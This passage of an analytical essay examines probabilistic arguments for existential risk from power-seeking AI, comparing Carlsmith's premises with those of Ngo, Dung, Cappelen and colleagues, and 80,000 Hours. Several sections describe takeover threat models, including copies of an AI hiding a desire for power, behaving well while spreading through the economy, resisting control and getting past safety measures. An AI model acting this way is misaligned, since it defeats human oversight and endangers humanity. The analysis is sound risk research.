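Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival really needs all three. People might have less than twenty years and still succeed, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose people certainly survive if they have all three, and survive with probability s if they don't. Then:

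P(survival) = 22.5% + (77.5% × s)

The chance of survival is 22.5% if s is zero and 61% if s is 50%. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, s would have to be about 94%. The disagreement is therefore about s, or how well people would cope when something important goes wrong, and neither way of arranging the premises can settle that.

Lifland made a similar complaint, comparing the problem to a board game in which a player works towards a position from which winning is very likely. For AI, that position might be a world in which aligned systems stop anyone from building a dangerous one. He argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will take over, when the harder task is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system capable of taking over.

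His point is strongest if the danger keeps coming back. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone deployed a system that took over, the chance of avoiding this for thirty years would be:

0.98^30 ≈ 55%

If people reached a safe position after ten years, the figure would be about 82%. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, which would also depend on human misuse of AI and on dangers unrelated to AI.

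Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises a related model, in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should consider disaster more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers depend on each other. The discussants in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, which builds on Carlsmith's premises, also thought his model leaned towards optimism. But they warned against replacing it with one in which survival requires everything to go right, which would lean towards pessimism.

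### Products and stated totals

If multiplying makes people's estimates too low, the totals they give directly should be higher than the products of their estimates for each stage. For most of the reviewers, the two figures are almost identical, but these reviewers may have got their totals by multiplying, so the reviewers whose figures differ are more informative.

| | Premises multiplied | Stated total |
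|---|---|---|
| Soares, quick six-premise version | 69% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Larger group of superforecasters, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% |

In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo wrote that he was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his probabilities for the six premises, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy. His total may also include catastrophes outside those premises. Lifland put the total for the premises at 30%, the same as his product, but gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

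Because the superforecasters' figures are medians, they needn't multiply to the median total, even if everyone's own numbers are perfectly consistent. Take three imaginary forecasters and two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

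Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, but the median forecaster's total is 18%. The fivefold gap between 0.2% and 1% in May 2023 could therefore have arisen without anyone committing the fallacy. In September 2022, the gap was in the opposite direction.

A better test is to multiply each superforecaster's own answers. Among the twenty who gave a number for every premise in 2022, the median product was about 0.14%, roughly half the median stated total of 0.3%. That fits the idea that multiplying lowers estimates, but some individual answers were very inconsistent. One person's answers multiplied to about 0.007%, but their stated total was 5%. Another's multiplied to 16%, compared with a stated total of 12%. Good Judgment had warned the forecasters about the fallacy and asked whether their product differed from their direct estimate.

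### Uncertainty about each premise

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, Bates replaced the single probability for each premise with a range of answers. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions were conditional on AGI being built, had no 2070 deadline, and excluded catastrophes caused by people deliberately misusing AI.

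A computer then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The resulting risk was below 3% in just over half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers to the other questions can't offset it because no probability can be above 100%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% depends on an unusual kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 50% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then about 25%, which is the figure to use for a bet, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%, so the finding that most simulated worlds are fairly safe doesn't make the overall risk 1.6%.

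Mixing different people's answers also removes the correlations between premises that Soares was worried about. Imagine that one person gives all six premises 10% and another gives them all 99%. The average of their two totals is 47%, but if we shuffle their answers, the average product is 2.6%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of shuffling them, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that ignoring correlation was a weakness but thought the lopsided spread of risks would remain if it were included. Carlsmith had also tried sampling from ranges of probabilities, and noted that this missed some correlations.

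The analysis is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Answers about whether a misaligned system could gain enough power to disempower humanity were among those that best separated safe simulated worlds from dangerous ones. Respondents who considered themselves experts put the chance that people would fail to stop such a system at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' estimates of the total risk. Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether people could contain a misaligned system, the question behind Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise.

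## Later estimates and arguments with other capability thresholds

In May 2022, thirteen months after making his report public, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. He announced this in short notes added to the report, without giving new figures for the premises. In one note he wrote that his "probability estimates" had shifted, so he had probably changed more than one of them.

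### What could have doubled the estimate

If Carlsmith had changed his mind only about Disempowerment, he would have had to change it a lot. With his other figures fixed, even certain disempowerment gives a total of only 12.8%, and a total above 10% requires a probability of more than 78%, almost twice his original 40%. Doing the same sum for every premise shows how few of them could explain the revision alone:

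| Premise | Figure in 2021 | Figure that gives a 10% total | Total if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | None | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | None | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 78% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | None | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 78% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | None | 5.4% |

If several figures moved together, small changes would have been enough. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh gives:

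74% × 91% × 46% × 74% × 46% × 95% ≈ 10%

So Carlsmith's probability for Disempowerment might have risen from 40% to 46% or to 78%, or stayed the same. He had told Soares that he was considering changing it, which is some reason to think it went up. But the new total isn't good evidence that he had become much more pessimistic about whether humans could recover from a trillion-dollar failure.

The new total may also cover more than the old one. Carlsmith's 5% excluded the percentage point or two he allowed for catastrophes outside his premises, but he described the new figure of more than 10% as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. If two points of the new figure come from outside the premises, the premises need to contribute only about 8%, and a Disempowerment figure of 62% would be enough for that.

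The table also helps with updating Carlsmith's estimate for recent AI progress. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but keeps his other 2021 figures gets 7.9%. To go above 10%, they also have to think that fast progress makes the later premises more likely, perhaps because it leaves people less time to prepare.

### The shorter version of the report

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for a book of essays about the long-term future. He posted this version in March 2023 as *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023), and Oxford University Press published the book, *Essays on Longtermism*, in 2025. Thorstad, one of the book's three editors, has criticised the argument for several years.

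Carlsmith's shorter version kept the argument's basic structure. Its premises still concern the period up to 2070, and each is still conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad took his 2024 statement of the premises directly from this version but dropped the conditions.

In the conclusion, Carlsmith mostly used words where the original report has percentages. He thought it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become feasible in his lifetime, and he expected strong incentives to build them. He found it quite plausible that stopping them from seeking power would be difficult. He also found it plausible that people would deploy them anyway, and that every effort to contain and correct the problem would fail. He gave only one number, a chance of more than 10% that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

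We can estimate how likely "plausible" has to be. If Timelines and Incentives keep their old figures of 65% and 80%, the probabilities of the next three premises have to multiply to more than 19% for the chance of disempowerment to pass 10%. That is about 58% each if they are equal. In 2021 they were 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 10.4%.

This conclusion ends at disempowerment and leaves out the Catastrophe premise, but Carlsmith gave that premise 95%, so leaving it out makes hardly any difference. His use of "within my lifetime" instead of "by 2070" also matters little, because he had chosen 2070 as a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. The figure appears in a book from 2025, but he had posted it by March 2023, before the 2024 and 2025 essays in which he reworked the case for expecting AI systems to seek power.

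Carlsmith also wrote in the conclusion that people are building something like a second advanced species, potentially much more powerful than humans, and so are "playing with a hotter fire than we have ever tried to handle". The original report used the same background picture, and it fits systems that only just meet his capability test no better here than it did there.

### Ngo's higher bar

*AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, gives the comparison with a second species a larger role. Carlsmith considered Ngo's argument the closest existing analysis to his own. Ngo argues that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will gain control of humanity's future.

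Ngo's threshold is superintelligence, by which he means being much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. A system that excelled only at hacking could meet Carlsmith's capability threshold but not Ngo's.

With this higher bar, Ngo is more confident about the loss of control than about the systems' goals. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* ranks his confidence in the four claims, each assuming the earlier ones. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, next most confident that such systems would gain control if they are misaligned agents, and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. Carlsmith's figure for Disempowerment, by contrast, ties with Alignment difficulty as the lowest of his six.

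The two men could agree completely about how AI will develop and still differ in this way. Humans are more likely to lose to a superintelligence than to a system that is better than them at a few things, but Ngo thinks whether they lose to a superintelligence still depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand and constrain the systems, and how well they cooperate politically.

Setting a higher threshold for intelligence doesn't establish what goals a system would have. Ngo worried that he might have relied too much on imagining AI systems as people when he predicted their goals, though he saw no clear way to avoid it. Humans succeeded because of a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence, and an AI system might have the intelligence without the drive. Thorstad criticizes the same weak point in his objections to instrumental convergence.

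Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments also differ in the role they give to large numbers of AI systems. Ngo expects human-level systems to become superintelligent partly by copying themselves, learning from each other and improving each other. Carlsmith argues that many limited systems could disempower humanity without any of them becoming superintelligent.

### Bars defined by what AI could do to humanity

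An argument can set its capability threshold at the ability to cause the catastrophe, rather than at a level of intelligence or skill at certain tasks. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It defines "extremely powerful" as having the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival.

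Under their definition, humanity fails to survive if everyone dies, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems ruled the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. That outcome might well satisfy Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, though, because nearly all humans would have lost political power.

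Cappelen and colleagues present their work as complementary to a 2024 argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who sets an even more demanding bar. Dung's argument is about AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity, and "capable" means that it would succeed if it tried. A chess champion is capable of beating a beginner in this sense, even in a game he decides to lose. The five premises are that by 2100:

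1. People will be able to build AI with this capability.
2. If they can, they will.
3. If they do, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition. The only gap Dung finds is that an attempt might begin before 2100 and succeed afterwards.

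Dung's definition also makes the fourth premise easier to defend, because a system that knows it would succeed doesn't have to consider what would happen if it failed. It has a reason to try if it values success more than cooperation, though it could prefer cooperation.

The argument then depends much more on the first premise. Dung thinks many systems that surpass humans only in some powerful fields, as in Carlsmith's capability test, could disempower humanity. They would think faster than people and never get tired. A company with enough computing power to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and the copies might help design stronger AI. People might also voluntarily put these systems in charge of important infrastructure.

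These are good reasons to think that such systems could be dangerous, but Dung's definition requires them to win if they try. That is much harder to show for a system with serious weaknesses, especially against organisations that have their own AI. The definition also excludes some systems that should worry people, such as one with a 40% chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

### Survival over thousands of years

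Cappelen and colleagues define a dangerous system less strictly than Dung, so they still have to argue that it would go on to destroy humanity. They describe four ways in which people might survive:

| Way to survive | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody works out how to build extremely powerful AI | AI has been improving quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
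| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country and company has a reason to keep going |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | They may compete with people for resources and resist human control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable any system that plans to destroy humanity | Safeguards have to keep working as AI improves |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones above it have failed, the risk is:

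50% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

If each of the four ways humanity could survive has a 90% chance of working, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 0.01%. At 10% each, it is about 66%. If extremely powerful AI is built, it has only a 25% chance of destroying humanity at 50% each, because good goals or good oversight can still prevent it.

The 6.25% covers a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's original 5% covers only the period to 2070. If the risk of destruction were a constant 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 4% over the 44 years from 2026 to 2070, but about 95% over 3,000 years. To have a good chance of surviving that long, people would have to push the yearly risk almost to zero and keep it there.

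Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can do this. Most safeguards depend on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Better AI may help people build better safeguards, but they expect some periods in which new dangers outpace the safeguards. They also expect developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one. These worries apply much more strongly over thousands of years than over the next few decades, so they give less support to Carlsmith's forecast.

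### Many human-level systems

Cappelen and colleagues don't think the danger requires superintelligence. They borrow the word "supernumerosity" for a future in which millions of human-level AI systems run large parts of the economy and control weapons, and then come into conflict with people.

Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) develop a similar story in more detail in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The AI systems they consider dangerous have long-term goals, can carry out complex plans, and understand themselves and the world very well. These systems also have highly advanced abilities compared with humans and with the AI of 2025.

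An earlier 80,000 Hours profile, by Hilton, used terms much closer to Carlsmith's, such as "strategically aware". The newer article, by Fenwick and Qureshi, includes long-term goals in its threshold. Carlsmith leaves them out of his, so he later has to explain why a system with short-term goals would want lasting power. Fenwick and Qureshi exclude such systems from the start, but they have to argue that companies will build systems that plan further ahead. They point out that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks, and that a system able to do weeks of work would be very valuable.

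That evidence shows AI systems are getting better at carrying out long plans. It is weaker evidence that they will have goals that outlast the task, because a system could spend a month building a program and then have no further use for power.

Fenwick and Qureshi describe three routes to disempowerment: a single superintelligence, an alliance of different advanced systems, or a huge number of copies of one roughly human-level system. They explore the last at length. Companies might run hundreds of millions of copies, a workforce comparable to a significant share of the world's working-age population. If the original system had a hidden desire for power, every copy would have it too. The copies could earn money, do research and speed up the development of robots, until people couldn't turn them off without wrecking the economy.

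These copies might still not cooperate with each other. In this story, people also have a long time to notice something wrong, because the copies have to behave well while they take over more and more of the economy.

A more serious problem is that the capability threshold rises during the argument. The systems in the story start at roughly human level, but when Fenwick and Qureshi explain why the loss of control would be permanent, they describe humans losing control to "vastly more capable systems". Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues had argued that human-level systems might be enough to threaten humanity, but in a reply to critics they doubt that people could deter AI systems "vastly more powerful than humans". Millions of human-level systems might produce much stronger successors, but that extra step needs its own argument.

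### The trade-off between the bars

Changing the bar doesn't have to change the risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that out of 100 possible futures, AI passes Carlsmith's test in 65. In 10 of those, some AI system could permanently disempower humanity if it tried, and in 5 of those 10 it tries. For simplicity, ignore every other route to disempowerment. We can calculate the same risk in two ways:

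- **Starting from Carlsmith's test:** 65% × 7.7% ≈ 5%
- **Starting from the ability to disempower humanity:** 10% × 50% = 5%

People have to defend the 7.7% figure if they use Carlsmith's test as the capability threshold, or the 10% figure if they use the ability to disempower humanity.

| Argument | What the AI must be like | Period covered | What is hardest to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, able to plan, and aware of what power does | To 2070 | That limited power-seeking grows into permanent disempowerment |
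| Ngo | Much more intelligent than humans | No deadline | That it has large-scale goals |
| Dung | Certain to disempower humanity if it tries | To 2100 | That anyone can build it |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Able to threaten humanity's survival | A few thousand years | That neither its goals nor human oversight prevents disaster |
| 80,000 Hours | Has long-term goals, understands its situation and has highly advanced abilities | No deadline | That human-level copies could take control and keep it |

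A threshold based on tasks is easier to check than one based on disempowerment. METR can give a model a programming task and compare it with skilled humans, though people may still disagree about whether the task brings enough power to count. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so researchers have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as whether the system can copy itself without help, and from how well the world could defend itself.

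Whether a system meets Dung's threshold can also change while the system stays the same. An AI system that could take over a country's power grid this year might fail next year because engineers had improved the grid's security. Someone using Dung's threshold would have to reassess the system every time defences improved or people gave AI control of something new. Carlsmith's test avoids this because it is tied to today's world.

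Carlsmith's approach also makes it easier to see how people might recover from a failure. He gives separate probabilities to a trillion dollars of damage and to the permanent loss of power that might follow. Dung considers the possibility that a weaker system will try to take over, fail and frighten people into stopping, but treats it as an objection to the premise that people will build capable AI. Two people could disagree about that premise because only one of them expects a frightening accident, and a reader couldn't tell this from their probabilities.

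Cappelen and colleagues treat accidents as a possible way for humanity to survive. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety measure hadn't stopped it. Because the disaster is prevented, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. They think safety researchers should be ready to use an accident or a near miss to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

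Defining the capability threshold as the ability to disempower humanity can also leave out cases where many separate, smaller power grabs together disempower humanity. Such cases could satisfy Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise but wouldn't satisfy Dung's fourth premise, which requires AI that is trying to disempower humanity.

### Catastrophe without power-seeking agents

All these arguments might misplace the capability threshold if AI could disempower people without planning to. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI doesn't have to be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* extends the worry about people handing power to AI beyond work and decision-making to art and companionship, where machines might also outcompete humans.

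Such losses fall outside Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only misaligned power-seeking. Ngo also acknowledged that AI could do harm by changing society, for example by making cyberattacks easier or concentrating economic power. In 2020 he gave such arguments little weight because hardly anyone had studied how these changes would lead to long-term harm.

It is unclear whether people could recover more easily from this kind of loss. AI systems that don't seek power won't hide or fight back when people try to replace them. But there might be no theft or escape to alarm anyone, and a company or country that went back to human workers would still fall behind its rivals.
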